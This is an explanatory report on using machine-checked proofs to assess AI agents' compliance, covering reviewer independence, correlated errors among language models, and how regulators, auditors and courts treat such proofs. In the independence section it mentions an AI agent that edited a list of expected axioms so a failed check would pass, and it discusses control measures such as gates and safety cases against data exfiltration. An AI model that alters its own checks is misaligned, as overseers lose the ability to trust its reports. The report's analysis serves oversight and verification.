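Inference is the process of running a trained model to get an output. A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular output. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's learned numbers without revealing them.
2. The provider runs the model and produces a proof that those numbers turn the given input into the given output.
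3. The recipient checks the proof without running the model or seeing the numbers.

These proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLM*, a 2024 paper by Sun, Li and Zhang, reported that their system took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters.

A proof of inference would stop a provider from secretly substituting a cheaper model, and it could show an auditor that an order came from the version of the agent that the firm had assessed. But it doesn't show that the order complies, because the proof would be just as valid for an order of $7.9 million as for one of $4.9 million.

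The same kind of cryptography would be more useful for compliance if the firm applied it to the gate. RISC Zero, for example, can prove that an ordinary program ran correctly. An outsider could combine a proof that the gate accepted an order with the theorem that the gate accepts only compliant orders, and conclude that the order complied with the limit for the capital figure used. The outsider would still have to trust that figure, the compiler and the cryptographic software. Klaus and colleagues warn that a bug in one step of that software can silently invalidate every proof it produces.

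### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want guarantees about the effects an AI system has on the world, and their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
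- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise of no harm. For a trading agent, the world model might describe how prices move and how the agent's orders affect them, and the specification might forbid losing more than $5 million in a day.

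Andrew Dickson set out the main objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that the dangers people worry about most involve systems too complex to describe accurately. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a model of the human body far beyond current science, along with detailed measurements of the people exposed to it.

Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for a range of outcomes, and the proof then has to cover all of them. Software can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch the AI system to a safe fallback when the two don't match. This helps only if the mismatch appears before the harm and a safe fallback exists.

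How well the reply works depends on the claim. If the agent buys shares for $4.9 million in cash, the firm can lose at most $4.9 million on them, whatever the market does. Proving this requires almost no world model. Proving that the agent will never destabilize the market would require a model of how other traders react. If that model allows for every possible reaction, probably no useful strategy can be proved safe, but if it leaves some out, one of those may cause a crash.

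Proving something about the neural network itself is a separate difficulty. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of networks for a prototype system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units that could be on or off and took a few numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft. A language model is far larger and accepts almost any text. The claim that it never writes an order above the limit would probably be false anyway, since a user could ask for one as an example.

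Research on proofs about language-model architectures has started with much simpler tasks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves minimum levels of accuracy for 151 small networks of the same general type as language models, trained to pick the largest number from a short list. Short proofs that still gave a good bound on accuracy required a detailed understanding of how the network worked, and nobody understands a large language model in comparable detail.

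Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme based on the guaranteed-safe approach. The advances in AI proof-writing help with the verifier, one of the approach's three components. The SymCrypt team could write its descriptions of processor instructions from the manufacturers' manuals, but no comparable manual exists for a financial market or the human body.

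## Judging whether the evidence is independent

Suppose the trading firm's AI agent wrote the formal version of the 10% rule, wrote the gate that enforces it and proved the gate correct. Another AI model then reviewed the formal version and approved it. The assessor must decide whether the review adds anything to the proof. It does if it is independent evidence, meaning that whatever caused the agent's errors does not also make the reviewer likely to miss them.

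"Independent" can mean different things, and a reviewer can be independent in one way but not in others:

- Independence of interest depends on who gains if the proof passes. A compliance officer whose bonus rises with trading volume lacks it. So does a model whose training rewarded accepted proofs, whether or not the model has anything like a motive.
- Independence of error depends on whether the author and the reviewer fail on the same cases. Two honest lawyers who learned the same mistaken reading of a rule from the same textbook lack it.
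- Independence of control depends on whether the author can alter the checker, the statement or the input data. The AI agent that edited a list of expected axioms to make a failed check pass had that kind of access.

If an outside audit firm reviews the specification with the same model that wrote it, the review will probably miss some of the agent's errors for the same reasons that the agent made them. This is true even if the firm gains nothing when the proof passes and keeps its files where the agent can't reach them.

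### What a sound checker settles

The proof itself can come from a biased or error-prone author if the checker is sound, because a sound checker rejects any proof of a false statement. The assessor only has to keep control of the checker and the files it reads.

A sound checker does not protect the specification in this way. If the agent mistranslates the limit as order ≤ 10 × capital, the kernel will accept proofs based on that formula, regardless of who gains from the looser limit or whether the reviewer made the same mistake. If the agent can replace the approved formula with a looser one, the kernel will check the proof against the replacement. Comparator prevents that substitution only if the assessor keeps the approved version.

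A language model could compare the formula with the policy, but its approval would not guarantee that the two match. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) argue that a check counts as evidence only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known limit, whatever the claim's author does. In their example, an organizer checks one of a conference schedule's J requirements, chosen at random. If the schedule breaks any requirement, the organizer finds the problem with probability at least 1/J. Nobody has established a comparable figure for a language model that judges whether a formal rule is faithful to the policy. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by the same researchers, acknowledges that the guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over when ordinary language models act as both prover and verifier. The value of a model's review therefore depends on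 how often it misses the errors that the formula's author makes.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system uses the majority output. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

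Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that they had strong reasons to trust.

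Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor grasp of geometry, not to the specification. The shared faults they had analysed all appeared at both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. The students had no access to one another's code and no reason to want one another's mistakes to pass. They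 were independent in interest and control, but their errors were still related.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper studied versions of one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. It concluded only that several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently.

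Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and the same specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems whose failures could be compared, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

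Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures, so much of the improvement may have come from outvoting it.

### What shared blind spots do to a review

The figures in this example are invented. A firm turns its policies into 1,000 formal clauses, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer examines all the clauses, and the firm corrects every error the reviewer finds.

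| Reviewer | Share of errors missed | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes unrelated to the author's | 1 in 10 | 45 | 5 |
| Shares the author's blind spots | 6 in 10 | 20 | 30 |

The kernel would accept valid proofs based on all 1,000 clauses in either case, including the 5 or 30 that are still wrong.

An accuracy score alone would not show whether a reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the author. Suppose the firm has each of them formalize 200 clauses for which experts have already settled the correct versions, and each gets 20 wrong, making both 90% accurate. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be wrong on about 20 × 20 ÷ 200 = 2 clauses, or one in ten of the author's errors. If they make the same mistake on 12 clauses, the reviewer would miss six in ten of the author's errors.

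Repeating the review helps only if the new reviewer tends to miss different errors. If 30 errors remain, a second reviewer who independently misses one in ten would leave about 3. Running the same reviewer again might leave nearly all 30, and the agreement between the two runs would look like evidence that few errors remain.

After the review, a qualified person can test the result by reading a random sample of 100 clauses, or one in ten. Each wrong clause has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample. If 30 errors remain, the chance of leaving them all out is about 0.9³⁰, or 4%, so a reader who recognizes any error in the sample has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only 5 errors remain, that chance is about 41%. Finding several errors would be strong evidence that the review had missed many. If the reader finds none, 30 remaining errors are unlikely, but some clauses could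 still be wrong.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models often share errors, although researchers have measured this on exam questions and programming exercises, not company policies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict:

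| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages leave out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so they don't measure the share of errors that a reviewer would miss. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even across developers, so choosing a better reviewer may not make its errors more independent. Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. The judges tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they had made the same mistake.

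Some wrong answers attract almost any model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this when they compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. They also tested a way to choose models that are likely to fail differently:

1. Collect two models' answers to the same open-ended questions.
2. Compress each answer separately, then compress the two together. If the combined file is barely larger than one answer alone, the answers share many patterns.
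3. Correct the result for patterns that come only from how often each character appears.

The pairs of models with the most similar answers averaged 0.167 and the least similar pairs 0.086, on a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance predicts. Choosing dissimilar models might reduce shared errors by about half but would not eliminate them.

The evidence closest to compliance work comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models probably explain part of that gap, since the lowest score was 57.7%. Models of similar ability gave similar answers,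 regardless of developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some shared errors came from flaws in the questions. Several depended on a document the models had not received, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. Similarly, a company policy that refers to a missing appendix could mislead both the author model and the reviewer model in the same way, even if they had nothing else in common.

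In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues studied 12 models on 224 programming problems. About 66% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than the formula in the 200-clause example predicts. On unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest allowed values, the figure rose to 72%. A majority vote of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Many of the models were small or are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

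### Whether another model is enough

A separate instance of a model starts without the first instance's reasoning, but it has the same learned weights. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a direct test in which six models judged their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each judgement took place in a fresh conversation that did not reveal which model had written the answer. After the analysis allowed for lenient reviewers and for errors that are hard for any model to spot, models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar result for difficult mathematics, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own responses.

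Some earlier evidence that models favour their own work is weaker than it looks. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. That objection does not apply to the medical test, because every answer under review there was wrong.

The size of the preference also varies by task. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured it as a ratio, where values above 1 mean that judges favoured their own output. The ratio was 1.48 on a programming benchmark and 1.03 on a health benchmark among the outputs most predictable to each judge. It was 1.88 for programming answers that a judge recognized as its own.

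Removing the author's name is unlikely to solve the problem. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) relabelled cybersecurity plans as the work of the model judging them, and the average score across 108 comparisons did not change. Together with the medical test, this suggests that a shared tendency to make the same mistakes matters more than the name on the work. A separate instance of the model can catch slips, but an assessor should not count its approval as independent evidence about the specification.

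A different model from the same developer is a better reviewer, but the relationship still affects its judgment. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept wrong solutions from their own family. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers when their output more closely resembled the solver's.

In *Trust but Verify*, however, the best result came from two models by the same developer. GPT-5.4 defended its answers to graduate-level science questions while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini challenged them. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 43% of the answers without revision, and 97.6% of those were right, compared with 62.8% of the rest. A strict reviewer from the same family can therefore be a useful filter. But the reviewer's approval was much less informative when Sedoc and colleagues used weaker pairs on a harder benchmark. In some cases, the answers the reviewer rejected were more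 likely to be right than those it accepted.

Of the three options, using a second developer's model has the strongest support. On all seven benchmarks in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among models from different families selected correct answers more reliably than one model judging its own candidate answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that strong reasoning models benefited most from review by a model from another family. But models from different developers still shared errors in the leaderboard comparisons, the Colombian law questions and the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment.

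Using a reviewer from a different developer also doesn't make the review independent of the trading agent's control. The agent can still influence the outcome if it chooses the reviewer, writes the reviewer's instructions or can resubmit a clause until it passes. The firm should run the review itself and record every attempt.

Before relying on a second developer's model, the firm can measure shared errors with a test like the one on 200 clauses. The test should include mistakes that the author model has made, because errors planted by a person may be easier for the reviewer to spot than errors that the two models share.

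Such a test works only when errors are fairly common. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. If the author and the reviewer each got one clause in 1,000 wrong, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only one clause in a million. No firm has enough clauses to test that prediction.

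### Who supplies each of the five items

Whether a proof counts as independent evidence depends on who supplied the statement being proved, the action or code, the proof, the checker and the input data. The table starts with the arrangement that relies least on the model. The assumptions this arrangement makes about the checker, the running code and the data also apply to any other arrangement that depends on those items.

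| The model supplies | Others supply | The result is independent evidence if | A sign that this is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proof | Statement, code, checker and data | The checker is sound, people have confirmed the statement, and the model can't alter either | The checker accepts a theorem known to be false, or the approved statement has changed |
| Proof and code | Statement, checker and data | The proved code is the code that runs, and the model has no way around it | The running program has a different fingerprint, or a trade has no entry in the gateway's log |
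| Proof, code and statement, with a human review | Checker and data | The reviewer knows the policy, gains nothing from a pass and decides test cases before seeing the formal version | An expert finds wrong clauses in a random sample that the reviewer approved |
| Proof, code and statement, with a review by another model | Checker and data | Tests show that the reviewer catches most of the author's actual errors, and the author can't influence the review | The two models make the same mistakes more often than their separate error rates predict |
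| Proof, code, statement and data | Checker | Someone else has reviewed the statement and confirmed the data from a separate source | The capital figure differs from the bank's records |
| Everything | Nothing | No assumption is enough until others check the proof, the statement and the data themselves | The only record of a successful check comes from the model |

The Riemann Hypothesis proof belongs in the top row, although a theorem of pure mathematics needs no running code or market data. A trading agent normally supplies at least the order along with its proof, so the firm can expect the second row at best.

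An assessor who receives a package from the bottom row can improve it with little effort by running the proof through a separate checker. Confirming the capital figure requires access to the bank's records. Reviewing the statement usually takes the most work, because someone has to compare it with the policy clause by clause.

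## What regulators, auditors and courts accept

Most regulators let a firm supply the evidence about its own systems, but they differ on who must review it and who is responsible if it is wrong. In aviation, a 2011 standard specifies when a formal proof may replace a test. Financial regulation, audit, AI law and the courts have no comparable standard, so an assessor has to work out what a proof could count as under their general rules.

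### Trading firms in the United States

SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker-dealer to have controls and to review their "overall effectiveness" at least once a year. The broker-dealer must follow written procedures for the review and keep a record of it. The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

The broker-dealer does this review itself, so it could file a proof written by its own AI agent as part of the record. The proof would support only part of the certificate, because a theorem about the 10% limit doesn't cover duplicate orders or unauthorized users. If the formal limit is ten times the firm's capital, the certificate is wrong even though the proof is valid.

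PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports the SEC's estimate that the paperwork takes about 160 hours a year at each of 500 broker-dealers. Reading a long formal specification clause by clause could take much of that time.

In the generative AI section of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, the industry body that oversees US broker-dealers, warns that AI agents may act without a person's approval or beyond the authority their users intended, and that their reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider human oversight, records of what agents do, and limits on their actions. A gate with a proof is one such limit, but it doesn't explain why the agent tried to place an order.

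### Trading firms in the European Union

The EU requires more people to take part in the annual review. RTS 6, the usual name for the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 9 sets out an annual self-assessment:

1. The firm's risk management function writes a validation report, with help from staff who have the technical knowledge.
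2. It informs the compliance function of any deficiencies.
3. The internal audit function, if the firm has one, audits the report.
4. Senior management approves the report.
5. The firm corrects the deficiencies.

All of these people can be the firm's own employees. A proof from the trading agent could support the validation report, but the risk management function is still responsible for writing it.

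Some of the required evidence has to come from tests. Article 10 requires the firm to run its systems at twice the highest message volume and twice the highest trade volume of the previous six months. A proof that the gate applies the correct formula does not show that it can handle that load.

ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing in February 2026 on how national supervisors should apply these rules. It recommends that supervisors examine how firms take AI into account in the annual self-assessment. Firms should state whether they comply with each article of RTS 6 and be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. ESMA describes the briefing as non-binding, but RTS 6 itself is law.

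The briefing also suggests a theorem that an assessor could ask for. Trading programs often split a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. ESMA expects firms to limit the size of both and to check the children's running total, because a faulty program can keep sending small orders that each pass. In a simplified form, the last check is:

child₁ + child₂ + … + childₙ ≤ parent

Knight Capital's router had no check of this kind. A firm that proved only that each child order was below the limit would not meet ESMA's expectations.

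RTS 6 requires someone chosen by senior management to review a material change before it reaches the live system. ESMA's examples include retraining a machine-learning component, changing a threshold and replacing a data feed. These affect the gate's proof in different ways:

- Retraining the agent leaves the proof valid, because the theorem assumes nothing about the agent.
- Raising the limit from 10% to 12% changes the formal statement, so the firm needs a new proof and a new review of the statement.
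- Replacing the capital feed also leaves the theorem true, but the firm needs new evidence that the feed is accurate.

A firm that gives clients direct access to a market must apply its own controls to their orders. ESMA says these controls must be separate from the clients' own, and that only the firm may set or change their limits. As under the US rule, a client's agent can offer a proof, but the firm must still do its own check.

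### Banks

US banks used to follow 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 11-7, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as OCC 2011-12. The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, so a supplier that now claims its product meets SR 11-7 is citing withdrawn guidance.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. These people may work for the bank, and the guidance treats the rigor of their review as more important than their position there. A second language model could help them find errors, but it has no standing to make the bank correct them.

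The guidance also advises banks to consider risk across several models, including risk from shared assumptions, data or methods. A bank could apply this to AI reviewers that may miss the same errors as the system they review.

However, the guidance does not cover most of the arrangement in the 10% example. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it excludes generative and agentic AI, such as the trading agent. It also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so the gate is not covered either. A statistical model that estimated an order's value could still be covered.

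The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers, although supervisors can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Under the guidance, banks should use their own risk management to choose controls for anything outside its scope. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

Banks can also bring in outside reviewers. Kaufman Rossin, an accounting and advisory firm, validated AI agents supplied by Bretton AI in October 2026. Such a review gives customers the opinion of someone who did not build the product. Customers should still ask who chose the tests, who paid for them, and whether the reviewer examined the version they are buying. In its guidance on suppliers' models generally, the Federal Reserve likewise accepts validation by inside or outside parties, but advises banks to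 understand the product, oversee outside work and keep monitoring results.

### Auditors and the self-review threat

The international ethics code for accountants identifies a "self-review threat", which is the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work they are relying on because they, or a colleague in the same firm, produced it.

Suppose an accounting firm translates a bank's lending policy into Lean. A year later, it audits the bank's accounts and relies on the same translation as a control over the loans. The auditors would be assessing their own firm's work, which creates a self-review threat. If the bank is a public interest entity, such as a listed company, the code forbids the firm from providing a service that might create this threat. For other clients, the firm must reduce the threat to an acceptable level, for example by using staff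 who did not work on the translation.

A proof from the bank's own AI agent creates no self-review threat for an outside auditor who had no part in it. The auditor can rerun the checker and compare the formal statement with the policy. If the auditor uses the same AI model to make that comparison, the model is reviewing its own translation. This may still fall outside the code's definition of a self-review threat, which covers work by the accountant or the accountant's firm. An assessor should therefore ask which models the auditor used as well as which services the firm has sold to the client.

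### Aircraft software

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, as a way to show that the software meets safety requirements. It lists objectives for each of several safety levels, with the most objectives at Level A, where a failure could cause a crash. A manufacturer supplies the evidence about its own software, and in the United States the regulator can authorize the manufacturer's employees to approve some of that evidence on the regulator's behalf.

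For certain objectives, DO-178C requires independence, which means that someone other than the developer of an item must verify it. The standard also allows a tool to do equivalent verification. A checker can therefore provide some of the required independence, if the evidence supports trusting it.

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, covers formal methods. It lets a manufacturer use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests, under several conditions:

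- The formal language must have a precise mathematical meaning.
- The method must be sound.
- The manufacturer must describe and justify every assumption.
- If the proof is about source code but the manufacturer wants credit for the compiled program, it must show that compilation preserves the property.

Even then, the manufacturer must run some tests on the aircraft's actual computer. People must also confirm that the formal requirements match the original ones.

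DO-330 covers the tools themselves. A tool needs qualification, meaning documented evidence that it works as intended, if a manufacturer uses it to skip, reduce or automate a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The amount of evidence depends on the damage the tool could do:

| Use of the tool | Possible harm | Qualification level (1 is the strictest) |
|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | It inserts an error | 1 to 4, depending on the software's safety level |
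| Checks the software, and its results justify dropping other work too | It misses an error that the other work might have caught | 4 for the two highest safety levels, otherwise 5 |
| Checks the software, with no other work dropped | It misses an error | 5 |

Suppose the trading gate were part of an aircraft, and an AI model wrote both its code and its proof. The proof checker would need qualification if its result replaced a test. The model would not need qualification as a proof writer, because the checker verifies every proof. It would not need qualification as a programmer if the manufacturer fully verified its code. Without full verification, the model would fall in the first row of the table. At the strictest level, the standard requires evidence for the tool comparable to that for the most critical aircraft software, and nobody has shown how a large language model could meet that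 requirement.

A financial regulator could borrow this arrangement by specifying which tests a proof may replace and what evidence the checker needs. Getting equally detailed requirements would be harder. Aircraft engineers write detailed requirements for each component before they verify it, while a firm's policy may leave unclear whether "available daily capital" means the day's opening amount or the amount remaining.

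### AI laws and safety cases

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding whether a person is creditworthy, the provider carries out the assessment itself under a procedure called internal control. The provider examines its own technical documentation, quality management and plans for monitoring the system after sale.

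Outside assessment applies mainly to biometric systems, such as those that recognize faces. A provider that has not fully applied the relevant EU standards must have such a system assessed by a notified body, an organization that a government has approved to assess products. AI in products such as medical devices falls under the rules for those products, which often require a notified body too.

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. AI for algorithmic trading is currently outside the high-risk category, according to ESMA, although the EU reviews the category every year.

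A lender could include a proof in its technical documentation to show that its AI system never approves a loan above a fixed limit. Under internal control, nobody outside the company would have to read the proof's formal statement before the product went on sale. A proof about a loan limit also does not address the Act's requirements for data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. An auditor could use a developer's proof as evidence, but would have to examine the statement it proves and the running system before drawing a conclusion from it.

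In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare safety cases before they train their most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Developers normally write the safety case because they have the most information about the system.

A simple safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't send data to the internet. Two supporting claims could be that the gateway blocks every unapproved address and that no route avoids the gateway. A machine-checked proof could establish the first supporting claim for the gateway's code. The second would require inspecting the network and trying to get around the gateway. A reviewer has to judge both and ask whether the safety case has left out a third, such as that the model can't persuade an employee to send the data.

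The choice of reviewer therefore matters as much as the quality of the proof. Even an outside reviewer needs enough access to test the gateway and shouldn't rely on the model under assessment to find missing claims.

### The English courts and Horizon

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and the common-law presumption took its place.

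The Post Office used records from its accounting system, Horizon, to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. Horizon showed money missing from their accounts, and many defendants had no way to show that the software was at fault. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, its supplier, could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed hundreds more.

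The presumption put the burden on the people with the least information. Fujitsu kept records of known errors, but a branch manager could not cite an error that nobody had disclosed. A trading firm's gateway log could create the same problem. If it recorded that every order had passed a formal check, a customer who disputed the record would need the formal policy, the proof files, the software versions and the capital data to find an error.

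The customer's expert could use those files to rerun the proof check, which was never possible with a Horizon balance. This makes a proof easier to challenge than an ordinary computer record, but only if the court orders the firm to disclose everything needed to repeat the check. Rerunning it would still not reveal that someone had altered the capital figure, just as Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts.

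The Ministry of Justice began seeking views on reform in January 2025. One difficulty is deciding which records should need proof of reliability, since almost every document now passes through a computer. Requiring an expert for every text message and photograph would overwhelm the courts.

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that presents an expert's opinion to show that the opinion is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and reliable methods. If the expert relied on AI, the court examines that too. In an abstract reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin identifies a gap when a non-expert reports what an AI system concluded. For example, no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as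 the culprit.

The proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying the requirements of Rule 702 to AI output that a party presents without an expert. It is not in force. Its progress so far has been slow:

- The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, critics argued that the rule could affect routine evidence such as location data, and that poorer parties could not afford the necessary experts.
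- In May 2026 the committee responsible for the rule revised it but did not send it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years.
- On 15 October 2026 the committee heard from experts in Boston. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" evidence from the ordinary use of software.

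Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, and Bellin's abstract says the proposal did not survive public comment. But the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) said in its May report that it would continue to study the revised draft, so it had not formally abandoned the rule by then.

A model-written proof would be hard to classify under a definition of AI-generated evidence. The draft defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A language model that translates a trading policy into Lean probably fits that definition, but Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, is ordinary software that applies fixed rules. A court could reasonably treat the translation as an expert opinion and the kernel's result as a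 calculation.

If the rule did apply, its four requirements would match questions an assessor should already have asked. The table applies these requirements to a proof that the $4.9 million order complied.

| Requirement in the draft | Evidence the firm would need |
|---|---|
| The output helps the judge or jury | An explanation of how the theorem relates to the dispute |
| It rests on sufficient facts or data | Bank records showing capital of $50 million, and a source for the order's value |
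| It comes from reliable principles and methods | A sound checker, and a list of the axioms the proof uses |
| It applies them reliably to the case | A review of the formal policy, and a match between the order in the proof and the order the firm sent |

The draft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system produced reliable output. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other evidence, such as convincing validation tests and studies showing a low error rate. Some commenters suggested that AI might one day be "self-validating", which would make an expert unnecessary. A machine-checked proof is close to self-validating in its logical steps, but the parties are more likely to disagree about the formal policy or the capital figure.

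In its note on the draft, the committee also tells courts to consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether the opposing party has enough information and access. A firm could make the output reproducible by disclosing the proof and the checker's settings. A review by another copy of the model would do little to provide independent evaluation.

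Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) already lets a party authenticate computer output by describing the process or system that produced it and showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines federal court opinions from 2020 to April 2026 to find out what would happen if the rule were repealed. Authentication is a lower standard than reliability. It might show that a log came from the firm's gateway without showing that the gateway applied the right policy.

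For now, a firm that wants to rely on a proof in a federal court would do best to call an expert who has read the formal statement and rerun the checker. The other side can then cross-examine someone about the translation and the data, which it can't do with a kernel or a language model.

### The place of a model-written proof

A proof can serve as the firm's own record, as support for a reviewer, or as the review itself. The table lists the most likely role for a model-written proof under each regime. Except in aviation, the roles listed are inferences from general rules.

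| Regime | Place of the proof | What others still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | The firm's own record | The broker-dealer reviews all its controls, and its chief executive certifies them |
| EU RTS 6 | The firm's own record and support for its reviewers | Risk management writes the report, internal audit examines it where that function exists, and senior management approves it |
| US bank guidance, if a bank chooses to apply its principles | Support for a reviewer | Sufficiently independent experts challenge the statement, data and use |
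| Accountants' ethics code | Support for an auditor | Auditors evaluate the proof without relying uncritically on their own firm's earlier work |
| Aircraft software | The review itself, for specific objectives | The manufacturer qualifies the checker where necessary, confirms the requirements and tests the software on the real computer |
| EU AI Act, internal control | The provider's own record | The provider assesses all the other requirements |
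| EU AI Act, notified body | Support for a reviewer | The notified body reaches its own conclusion |
| Independent audits and safety cases | Support for a reviewer | The reviewer tests the assumptions and looks for missing claims |
| English courts | The firm's own record, which benefits from the presumption | The opposing party has to produce evidence of a fault |
| US federal courts | Support for an expert witness | The expert defends the statement, data and method, and the judge decides whether to admit the opinion |
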